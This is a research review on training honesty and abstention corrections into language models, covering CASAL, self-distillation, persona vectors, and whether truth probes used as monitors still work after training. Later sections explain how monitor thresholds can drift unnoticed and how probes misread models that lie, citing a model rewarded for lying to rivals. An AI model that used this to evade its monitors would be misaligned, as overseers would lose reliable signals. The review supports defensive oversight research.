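Training on one task can damage abilities it doesn't target, including truthfulness. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. They compared supervised fine-tuning on expert answers with on-policy self-distillation, in which only the teacher sees an expert answer. Before training, the model scored 47.9% on TruthfulQA.

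| Training task | TruthfulQA after supervised fine-tuning | After on-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36.8% | 46.5% |
| Tool use | 37.5% | 47.3% |
| Medicine | 39.8% | 47.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered truthfulness by 8 to 11 points, although no task was designed to change it. Self-distillation lowered it by at most 1.4 points and also did better on the new tasks. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills under self-distillation but not under supervised fine-tuning. This is a good reason for a developer who plans several rounds to prefer on-policy training to training on a fixed set of corrected answers.

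The case for self-distillation is weaker when it is compared with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts or an earlier successful attempt. In training on programming problems, SDPO struck a better balance than GRPO between learning the task and keeping other abilities.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. With a frozen teacher, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the base model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that followed the student, the model collapsed after the third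 stage. GRPO ended above the base model in every category. Such damage probably takes more than one task to build up, so a test after one round can't show that a loop is safe.

### Why later rounds add less

Even when the loop works perfectly, its gains shrink because each round leaves fewer errors to correct. In the filter example with random errors, the three rounds add about 24, 11 and 4 percentage points, although the filter is equally accurate each time. Gains shrink faster with a perfect scorer that picks the best of four samples. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question would reach 97% in one round, leaving at most 3 points for all later rounds. If the model never produces a true answer to a question, selection doesn't improve its accuracy on that question in any round.

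The effect of repeated steering depends on the method. Mirror steering would change nothing if training had already moved the student's activations to the honest side of its boundary. Uniform steering would shift the activations again, and ITI's results suggest that this could produce more "no comment" replies instead of more true ones. The developer could compute a new vector from the student each round, but that requires false answers to contrast with true ones, and a more truthful student gives fewer false answers.

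There is some direct evidence from mathematics that repeated training brings smaller gains. In *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO with a frozen teacher raised average accuracy on five tests from 67.4% to 71.9%. During training, the student's predictions moved steadily closer to the teacher's, leaving less to learn from. Replacing the teacher with a copy of the current student every ten steps, then freezing it again, raised the average to 72.9%, a further gain about a quarter as large as the first. Updating the teacher continuously at the fastest rate tested gave 65.3%, which is worse than no training. If this carries over to honesty corrections, separate rounds with a fixed teacher are safer than a teacher that changes at every step.

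A developer can also repeat the correction without changing the model's weights. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called SIMS. In each round, the steered model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge sorts them into better and worse, and the researchers fit a new steering function to the activations from the two groups.

The SIMS experiments measured general answer quality on Llama-3-8B by how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. The score rose from 2.9% without steering to 11.9%, 13.2% and 20.1% over three rounds, then stayed at about 20% for two more. A separate reward model ranked the answers in the main experiments, but letting Llama rank its own worked about as well. These runs cut answers off at 128 tokens, which made the unsteered model look unusually bad. With a limit of 2,048 tokens,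 the unsteered model scored 20.6% and SIMS scored 26.4%, so the gain shrank from about 17 points to about 6.

SIMS can still accumulate errors, because each steering function is trained on answers generated with the previous one. But a developer can easily reverse a bad round by deleting the latest function and going back to the one before. To be able to do the same when training the weights, a developer has to save a copy of the model after every round and have a test that can identify the last good one.

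## Is it better to train on internal states than on text?

A student model can train on a steered model's shifted activations instead of its text. This has worked at least as well as training on text for teaching models to abstain from questions they can't answer, and it took much less data. The two methods did equally well at reducing sycophancy. Training on text worked better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in extra text to get the model to comply.

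### How CASAL works

The best-tested method for abstention is CASAL, short for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed it at Meta and presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*. ("Amortized" means paying a cost once, in training, instead of at every use.) For Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, it works as follows:

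1. Sort the questions. Sample ten answers to each question and compare them with the reference answer. If at least seven are right, the question counts as known, and if at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. Drop the rest, which make up about 7% of the TriviaQA dataset and 5% of PopQA.
2. Compute two vectors. Run the original model on every question and save its activation a₀(x) at the last token of the prompt, in layer 16. Average these activations over the known questions to get m_k and over the unknown ones to get m_u. The vectors are v_k = m_k − m_u and v_u = m_u − m_k.
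3. Store the targets. The target t(x) is a₀(x) + αv_k for a known question and a₀(x) + αv_u for an unknown one, with α = 4.
4. Train one layer. Adjust a weight matrix in that layer's MLP until the activation a(x) is close to its target, and leave all other weights alone.

The loss is

L = average over unknown x of ‖t(x) − a(x)‖² + average over known x of ‖t(x) − a(x)‖².

The loss contains no text, so the model never trains on an example of abstaining. CASAL works only because later layers already tend to produce an abstention when the activation lies far enough along v_u. Llama declined about half of the unknown questions in one test before training, so it already had this tendency.

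CASAL labels a question as known or unknown based only on whether the model usually gives the reference answer. If a model were asked for Australia's capital ten times and answered "Sydney" every time, CASAL would label the question unknown and train the model to say it doesn't know. This would remove a false answer, but if the model represents Sydney as the capital, "I don't know" is less honest than "Sydney".

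Before CASAL, *Representation Engineering* trained low-rank adapters so that a model's activations matched its original ones plus a contrast vector. CASAL extends this approach by using opposite vectors for known and unknown questions.

### How it compares with training on text

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They trained on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA and tested on the web part, trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another, and trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, a separate dataset. The first table shows how often each model attempted to answer unknown questions.

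| Method | TriviaQA web | PopQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 24.2% | 12.8% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

The second shows the cost on known questions, as the share each model got right and the share it declined.

| Method | TriviaQA web: right, declined | PopQA: right, declined | EntityQA: right, declined |
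|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8%, 7.9% | 91.1%, 18.2% | 95.8%, 12.9% |
| SFT | 90.3%, 15.1% | 85.7%, 20.9% | 80.8%, 29.8% |
| DPO | 88.1%, 16.3% | 84.0%, 19.2% | 87.4%, 22.0% |
| GRPO | 87.3%, 18.1% | 81.0%, 21.1% | 85.2%, 17.3% |
| CASAL | 90.1%, 11.7% | 84.3%, 19.1% | 95.8%, 13.8% |

On TriviaQA and PopQA, all four methods reduced attempted answers by similar amounts. CASAL led SFT by 3 points on one dataset and less than 1 point on the other, with error margins of 1 to 2 points. Both methods lost roughly 6 to 7 points of accuracy on known questions.

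CASAL stands out on EntityQA, where it lost almost no accuracy on known questions while SFT lost 15 points. But the original model's EntityQA figures, 50.74% and 95.82%, are suspect. They match its TriviaQA web figures to the second decimal place, and elsewhere the paper gives its accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.59%. Someone probably copied the numbers into the wrong row. The size of the fall from 50.7% to 11.7% is therefore unreliable, although CASAL's lead over the other trained models doesn't depend on the starting figures.

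CASAL also needs little data. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat SFT and DPO models trained on 12,800. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and science stayed within half a point of the original model's. Yang and colleagues estimate that CASAL takes about a thirtieth of the compute of LoRA, but they count only the last step, not the run that produces the stored activations. The exact ratio hardly matters, since training finishes in two to five minutes on one GPU.

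Some of CASAL's lead may come from weak baselines. Yang and colleagues searched over layers, steering strengths and learning rates for CASAL, but report a single learning rate for SFT and DPO. Their description of the DPO data is also puzzling. Read literally, the chosen answer always attempts the question and the rejected one always declines, which would teach a model to abstain less. For SFT, they filtered examples by a "steering-derived" refusal score, which suggests some of the text came from the steered model. If so, SFT and CASAL were trained on different targets from the same steered model. That would be the right comparison for this question, but the description is too unclear to be sure.

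The scoring is also crude. An answer counts as declined if it contains a phrase such as "do not have" or "difficult to", and as right if it contains the reference answer, so the same answer can count as both. On PopQA's known questions, the original model scored 91.1% right and 18.2% declined. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its answers counted as both.

The scorer can also count falsehoods as abstentions. One of the trained model's answers begins "I do not have information" on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, but then describes a Duke of Nemours who lived from 1868 to 1926. Louis died in 1896. The scorer accepts the whole answer because of its opening phrase.

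### Does the trained model match live steering?

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), an inference-time steering method from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues. CAA adds a mean-difference vector to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far on how much of an honesty correction survives training.

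On unknown questions, CASAL and CAA reduced attempted answers by similar amounts across most layers. Retention was therefore probably close to 1, but the results appear only as a graph, so it can't be calculated exactly.

CASAL reduced accuracy on known questions less than CAA did. CAA's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, while CASAL's in layers 10 to 20 was above 80% according to the text, or 70% to 80% according to the graph's caption. Comparing a late layer for CAA with middle layers for CASAL exaggerates the difference. The main experiments use CASAL at layer 16, and the appendix gives no figure for CAA at that layer.

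It also matters which vector CAA added to the known questions, but Yang and colleagues don't specify this. Ordinary steering would add v_u to every question, because nobody labels questions as known or unknown during live use. That would push the model towards abstaining on known questions too, so some harm is to be expected. CASAL's training had these labels and pushed the model away from abstaining on known questions.

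### A sorting rule as well as a shift

After training, the student gets no labels either, so its weights must determine which way to shift the internal state for each question. Some algebra shows how they can do this when CASAL trains the MLP's last matrix.

Let z(x) be the input that this matrix receives for question x. All the earlier weights stay fixed, so z(x) never changes, and changing the matrix by ΔW changes the activation by ΔW z(x). Since v_u = −v_k, the targets require a change of +αv_k on known questions and −αv_k on unknown ones. A change that minimises the squared error is

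ΔW = α · v_k · wᵀ,

where w holds the weights that best predict +1 for known questions and −1 for unknown ones from z(x), again by squared error. So w is a probe, and the trained activation is

a(x) = a₀(x) + α (wᵀz(x)) v_k.

The activation gets the full shift towards an answer if wᵀz(x) is 1 and the full shift towards abstention if it is −1, but barely moves if it is 0.1. If the probe misclassifies an unknown question as known, the activation moves towards an answer, which may make the model more likely to guess than before.

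The student has therefore learned to sort questions as well as to apply a shift. CASAL differs from CAA both in being trained into the weights and in being able to treat questions differently, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the results. A fairer test would steer the original model live, using a probe to choose between v_k and v_u for each question. Mirror steering already makes a similar choice at each token. If live steering with a probe did as well as CASAL on known questions, the sorting would explain CASAL's results on those questions, and training the correction in would only have preserved its effect.

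CASAL fits w only at the last token of the prompt, but the edited matrix acts on every token, including those of the answer. The loss doesn't control wᵀz at those other positions. The stable scores on general benchmarks suggest that the side effects are small on ordinary tasks.

An internal feature can help distinguish what a model knows from what it doesn't, yet still be unsuitable for steering the model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino examined Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. One internal feature ranked known entities above unknown ones about 81% of the time, and an ordinary probe did so about 89% of the time. But Vicentino concluded that steering with such features induced hallucination instead of calibrating the model. Yang and colleagues haven't systematically tested CASAL on reasoning models.

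### Why the clusters move apart

Yang and colleagues found that activations for known and unknown questions formed more distinct clusters after training, and they interpret this as a clearer knowledge boundary. The loss produces part of this separation by design.

Suppose an activation is a single number that averages +1 for known questions and −1 for unknown ones. Then v_k is 2 and v_u is −2. With α = 1, the average targets are +3 and −3, so the gap between the averages grows from 2 to 6. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2α, which is 9 at CASAL's setting of α = 4.

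The clusters don't spread out as they move apart, because every target in a cluster moves by the same amount. Yang and colleagues measure separation by the silhouette score, which compares an item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one and has a maximum of 1. With two known questions at 0.5 and 1.5 and two unknown ones at −0.5 and −1.5, the score is 0.47. At α = 1, the score rises to 0.83 once the student reaches its targets, regardless of what the student then answers.

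On new questions, the gap widens only if the sorting rule generalises, so the score there is somewhat informative. But SFT, DPO and GRPO unsurprisingly separated the clusters less, since their losses aren't designed to separate them. During CASAL training, attempted answers to unknown questions fell as the clusters separated, and the two were closely correlated (R² = 0.945). Both are expected to change as training proceeds, so the correlation doesn't show that the separation caused the model to abstain.

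All of this evidence concerns short factual questions. Yang and colleagues got similar reductions with a model that answers questions about images, though on photographs of food it declined to answer 25.4% of the questions it knew after training, up from 13.9%. None of the tests gave a model a reason to lie. CASAL's vectors separate questions the model can answer from those it can't, so a question whose answer the model knows but hides would already count as known. CASAL would push the model to answer that question, but not necessarily truthfully.

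### Training towards an honesty direction

An earlier experiment by Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, is closer to the problem of lying. Ackerman ran Llama-2-13B-chat on statements with correct true-or-false labels and an honest persona, and on others with wrong labels and a dishonest persona. The mean difference between the activations, scaled to length 1, gave an honesty direction v. The training loss on activations was

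L = 0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2,

where h is the activation at one position near the end of the prompt, in layers 11 to 17, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when h points along v and 0.5 when it points the opposite way. A second, more lightly weighted loss on the answer token kept the output coherent.

This target is riskier than CASAL's. A cosine of 1 requires h to be a multiple of v. A student that reached zero loss would therefore have activations pointing in the same direction for every question, and those activations would lose whatever else they represented. CASAL's target keeps the original activation and adds to it. This difference may explain why Ackerman found it easy to push the training too far and get gibberish.

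For comparison, Ackerman trained another copy with the token loss alone to output the letter of the correct option. Both versions improved slightly on simple facts, where the original model already did well. On two-option questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, live steering had little effect, but the vector-trained model improved significantly.

Ackerman then tested whether this carried over to open-ended prompts. The prompts were 20 moral questions, such as what to tell a child who asks if Santa Claus is real, and 21 scenarios with a motive to lie, such as one in which a travel agent on commission is asked about a dirty resort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each model's response was more or less honest than the original model's. The remaining cases were ties.

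| Model | Moral questions: more honest, less honest | Motive to lie: more honest, less honest |
|---|---|---|
| Live steering | 60%, 20% | 62%, 38% |
| Token loss only | 30%, 30% | 33%, 24% |
| Vector and token loss | 65%, 15% | 71%, 19% |

In direct comparisons over all 41 prompts, the vector-trained model beat live steering 51% to 27% and the token-trained model 61% to 27%. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and barely so. GPT-4, the other judge, gave similar results. Training the vector into the weights therefore seems to have lost little of the steering effect, but 41 prompts are too few to conclude much more.

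The comparison is also unfair to training on text, because the token-trained model learned only to output "A" or "B" for simple facts. Its failure to generalise doesn't show that a student trained on full honest answers would fail too. Ackerman's measurements suggest that the two losses produced different solutions. The vector-trained model's activations aligned strongly with the honesty direction in the trained layers. The token-trained model's activations aligned with it less than the original model's did, even though its answers about simple facts had improved.

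In an earlier version of the experiment, steering towards dishonesty affected the vector-trained model less than the original on TruthfulQA questions. The token-trained model was no less affected than the original. This difference could arise simply because vector training had already moved the activations further towards honesty. If an activation is at +1 along the honesty direction, subtracting 2 moves it to −1, but if training has already moved it to +4, the same subtraction leaves it at +2. The vector-trained model would then be resistant to one vector at a given strength rather than to dishonesty in general.

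### Where text does as well or better

The cleanest comparison of the two kinds of target comes from the work on sycophancy by Irpan and colleagues, because both versions learn from the same source, the model's own processing of a prompt without the user's opinion. The text version trains on the resulting answer. The activation version minimises

L = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(opinionated prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

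where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model, which stays fixed. It uses no answers at all.

Activation training and text training had similar results against sycophancy, though activation training tended to reduce it slightly more and text training tended to improve general knowledge more. Text training worked better against jailbreaks, possibly because the activation loss requires matching tokens in the two prompts. Training on all positions was unstable, so Irpan and colleagues used only the ending that the two prompts share. That ending can shrink to a single token if a jailbreak adds text at the end of a request.

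Their live test also suggests a limit on methods that train one layer. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 65% of the time when they replaced its activations only at layer 20, compared with 86% when they replaced them at every layer. Training a single layer was enough for CASAL to teach abstention, but a correction that works through many layers could lose much of its effect if a developer trained only one of them.

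Text is also easier to filter than stored activations, because a developer can read it. Training on activations requires the student to share the teacher's internal representation, which is easy in self-distillation but not when the teacher is a different model.

A developer can train on both internal states and text. Ackerman's main experiment combined a vector loss with a token loss, and *IA2* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning works better when a model also learns to match the activations it produces with worked examples in its prompt.

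## Do the internal signals still mean the same thing after training?

A developer who has distilled a correction may want to keep the probe or steering vector behind it, to monitor the student or to correct it again. Training can break both tools even if nothing in it rewards a high probe score. (Training that does reward one adds deliberate pressure, which is a separate problem.) A signal can change in four ways:

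- The truth direction rotates, so the probe reads along a slightly wrong line.
- Activations shift along the direction, so a threshold set on the old model misfires.
- The probe still separates true from false, but the direction no longer affects what the model writes.
- Nearly every output scores as honest, so the score no longer distinguishes between outputs.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary post-training, distillation for reasoning, or fine-tuning on narrow topics, not distilled honesty corrections.

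### Truth directions mostly survive ordinary post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and the developer's finished Instruct model. For each version, it computes a truth direction as a mean difference from five datasets and tests it on a sixth.

The base Llama direction, used as a probe, classified statements in the Instruct model with 81% to 99% accuracy. The Instruct model's own direction scored within 4 points of this on every dataset, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

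They also tried to flip the model's verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by steering with the directions. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If that difference is −0.6 for false statements before steering and 0.7 afterwards, the effect is 1.3 out of a possible 1.6, or 0.81. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Test dataset | Base direction in base model | Instruct direction in Instruct model | Base direction in Instruct model |
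|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction steered the Instruct model slightly better than the model's own direction on five of the six datasets. Mistral gave similar results.

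This is good evidence for an easy case. The models only had to judge short statements after four worked examples. Also, unlike ordinary post-training, distilling a truth-steered teacher is meant to move activations along the truth direction, at least indirectly.

Refusal directions, which Du and colleagues computed from harmful and harmless requests, transferred much worse. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Adding the Instruct direction made the model refuse every harmless request, compared with 8% for the base direction. Adding the base direction worked better on the supervised fine-tuned version, which then refused 85% of harmless requests.

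The difference probably arises because models learn most refusals during post-training, whereas the base model already represents truth. Training a model to say "I don't know" as an honesty correction could resemble refusal more than truth in this respect, though Du and colleagues didn't test abstention.

"Entropy neurons" affect a model's confidence by making its token probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. In the models studied, largely the same neurons played this role before and after post-training, so they can't explain why the models' confidence changed.

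### Rotation costs less than the angle suggests

A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. The separation between two classes is the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations. If the classes form round, equally spread clouds and the line between their centers rotates by an angle φ, an unchanged probe keeps a fraction cos φ of the separation, which is 82% at 35°.

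The effect on accuracy is smaller still. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. With a separation of 2, the AUC is 0.92. A 35° rotation lowers it to 0.88, and it reaches chance only at 90°.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the angles predict, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights. Directions built from irrelevant labels, such as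 whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan trained probes for four properties, none of them honesty, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in about 2% after storing the weights at lower precision, which changes the model's behaviour very little. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, and in 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

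The studies may disagree partly because their probes read different token positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, next to where the answer begins. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two kinds of position by moving probes for whether a text was AI-written between base and post-trained versions of six model families. Probes that read the text itself lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average, while those that read the last prompt position lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Post-training evidently reorganises activations most just before the answer begins, where many honesty probes read.

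How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's success on benchmarks during pretraining. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. A LoRA-based type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

### When the old threshold misfires

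AUC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe gives true statements an average score of +2 and false ones an average of −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags everything below 0. Training then raises every score by 1.5.

| | Average, true | Average, false | False statements flagged | True statements flagged |
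|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, threshold 0 | +2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| After training, threshold 0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% |
| After training, threshold 1.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

With the old threshold, the monitor misses 31% of false statements instead of 2%. The AUC stays at 0.998, so a developer who checks only the AUC would not notice the change. Training a steering vector into the weights could easily cause this kind of shift, because a uniform vector moves both true and false answers towards the honest side.

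Tsatsos's probes had a similar problem in the other direction. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Yet the AUC for telling those prompts from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also shifts activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models built from seven originals. The training topics included false facts about baking, risky financial advice and number sequences that make a model favor cats. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

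When the researchers added those averages to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation, it wrote about the topic of its fine-tuning, such as cakes or risky investments, in response to unrelated prompts. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the shift, but the model sometimes learned its intended lesson less well.

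The study didn't test any probe thresholds, so the effect on probes is an inference. If fine-tuning adds a roughly constant vector δ to the activations, the score of a probe with direction θ changes by about θ · δ on every input. The change is zero if δ is at right angles to θ, but it is probably nonzero for a student trained only on truth-corrected answers, because those answers share the property that the probe measures. However, the study measured shifts at the start of a text, and the shift might be smaller for a probe applied at the end of an answer.

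### Trait directions and steering during training

Researchers working on persona vectors try to control such shifts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. An automated procedure builds each vector from a plain description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering if it adds a constant vector along an existing trait direction. Lambert describes a way to anticipate such shifts by flagging training examples whose activations differ strongly from the base model's along a trait direction.

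These directions can remain usable even when training rotates them a long way. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from OLMo-3-7B after as little as 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest vectors still steered the finished Instruct model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73°).

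A developer can subtract an unwanted trait's vector during generation, or *add* it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The second option is called preventative steering. If the added vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. Once the developer removes the vector, the trait should be weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compares steering during training with steering afterwards, using Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 79% with steering during training and 37% with steering afterwards. Steering afterwards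 also damaged general knowledge, which steering during training left largely intact.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that induced hallucination or sycophancy. Even at the highest strength, preventative steering left hallucination scores at 70% to 95%. Steering during generation brought both traits below 6%, but it was tested on the original models, which had never trained on the harmful data and started at 4% to 34%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method works better. Preventative steering may have been weaker here because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

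The audit found that the hallucination vector affected more than hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering with this vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while general knowledge hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and the steering may have counteracted that. Either way, a vector's label describes only part of what it does, so a change in its reading doesn't necessarily mean that the labeled trait has changed.

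### When the signal no longer drives the output

A distinction can remain readable in a model's activations even when steering along it no longer works. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested questions that invite errors such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the steering strength between +5 and −5 along a probe's direction steadily changed the rate of biased answers between 31% and 69%, a range of 37.5 percentage points before rounding.

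They then applied the same kind of steering to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which comes from the same base model but was trained on R1's reasoning. They tried four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate. At layer 31, the rate of biased answers varied by only 5.0 points over the full range of steering strengths, and didn't rise or fall steadily. A linear probe could still detect the distinction.

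Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to steering with a fixed vector at a fixed scale, so stronger or multi-layer steering might work. Their results may differ from those of Du and colleagues for several reasons. Du and colleagues steered with mean differences and measured an immediate one-word verdict, while a reasoning model writes a long passage before its final answer and can depart from the steered path at many points.

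Other evidence suggests that detecting a concept transfers more easily than steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used linear maps fitted between different models' activations to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs. However, the paper compared separate models rather than one model before and after training.

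Training can also do the reverse and connect a signal to the output. Laubrock asked models to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but some models' own answers did not. Converted to AUC, the answers of the base OLMo 2 scored 0.71, and those of the base Apertus 1.5 scored 0.27, worse than chance. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.99 and 1.00. Probe accuracy was still perfect after fine-tuning, so it didn't show that the answers had changed.

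The same experiment shows how a truth direction can change its meaning. Laubrock also fitted probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to negated statements. The AUC was 0.18 and 0.16 in the two base models, so the direction apparently tracked whether a city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes fitted the same way after supervised fine-tuning had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.98.

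A distilled honesty correction might work like this, by making better use of information the model already represents. If so, a developer could see a large gain in truthfulness with no change in the probe's accuracy. Truthfulness can also fall without a comparable loss of internal information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how strongly a model's claims depended on facts it had observed, on a scale from 0 to 1. RLHF reduced the score from 0.575 to 0.269, although the model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that its beliefs had largely survived.

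### When nearly everything scores as honest

If distillation works, most of the student's outputs should score as honest. But uniformly high scores could also mean that training moved every activation towards the honest side, including those for false answers. The loss in Ackerman's *Representation Tuning* pushes towards this result.

Sometimes the problem is only scale. A probe that converts scores to probabilities turns a score of 5 into 0.993 and a score of 8 into 0.9997, so answers with clearly different scores get almost the same probability. The developer can compare the raw scores instead. If the raw scores of true and false answers also overlap, no threshold will fully separate them.

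Even an unchanged probe becomes less useful as false answers become rarer. Suppose a probe flags 90% of false answers and 5% of true ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are false, the probe raises 360 correct alarms and 30 false alarms. If training reduces the number of false answers to 20, the probe raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false alarms, so most of its alarms are now wrong even though its error rates haven't changed.

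On one of Laubrock's text collections, the probes had already reached the maximum score in 89% of the transfer comparisons, so small changes in the activations could go undetected. Perfect scores on easy statements about cities are therefore weak evidence that a truth representation hasn't changed.

### What frozen and refitted probes each show

A frozen probe tests whether the old reading still works, which is what matters to a developer who leaves a monitor running. A refitted probe tests whether the updated model's activations still contain the information in any form that a linear classifier can find. It takes both to interpret a failure:

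| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survived, but the threshold may have moved |
| Fails | Works | The information survived in a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it there |
| Works | Fails | The data for refitting were inadequate or ambiguous |

Duan's results mostly fit the second row. In 42 cases, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A developer who refits the probe after every update and reports only the new accuracy would see almost no sign of drift, even if every old monitor had stopped working.

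Refitting a probe can also make its signal appear to drift. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should tell it to an ally and give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on conversations with the ally, then tested it on those with the rival. Across 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for a probe refitted for each prompt, and from 0.875 to 1.000 for a single frozen probe. The weights were identical throughout, so training can't explain the difference. With one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival conversations, although both had classified the ally conversations perfectly.

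When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer it should give are always the same. A probe fitted only on these conversations may learn either, and if it learns the answer, it gets the truth backwards when the model lies to a rival. Distilling an honesty correction could create the same ambiguity. If nearly all of a student's answers are true, a probe refitted on them can't separate what is true from what the model is about to output. The refitting data need to include cases where the two differ. In a Gemma model rewarded for lying to rivals, adding rival conversations to the fitting data raised the probe's AUC from 0.006 to 1.000, though it also doubled the number of examples.

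Prompt differences can also confuse comparisons between checkpoints. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes fitted on bare statements pointed in largely different directions from those fitted when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Testing a base model on plain text and its student in a chat format could therefore produce an apparent rotation in the truth direction that training didn't cause.

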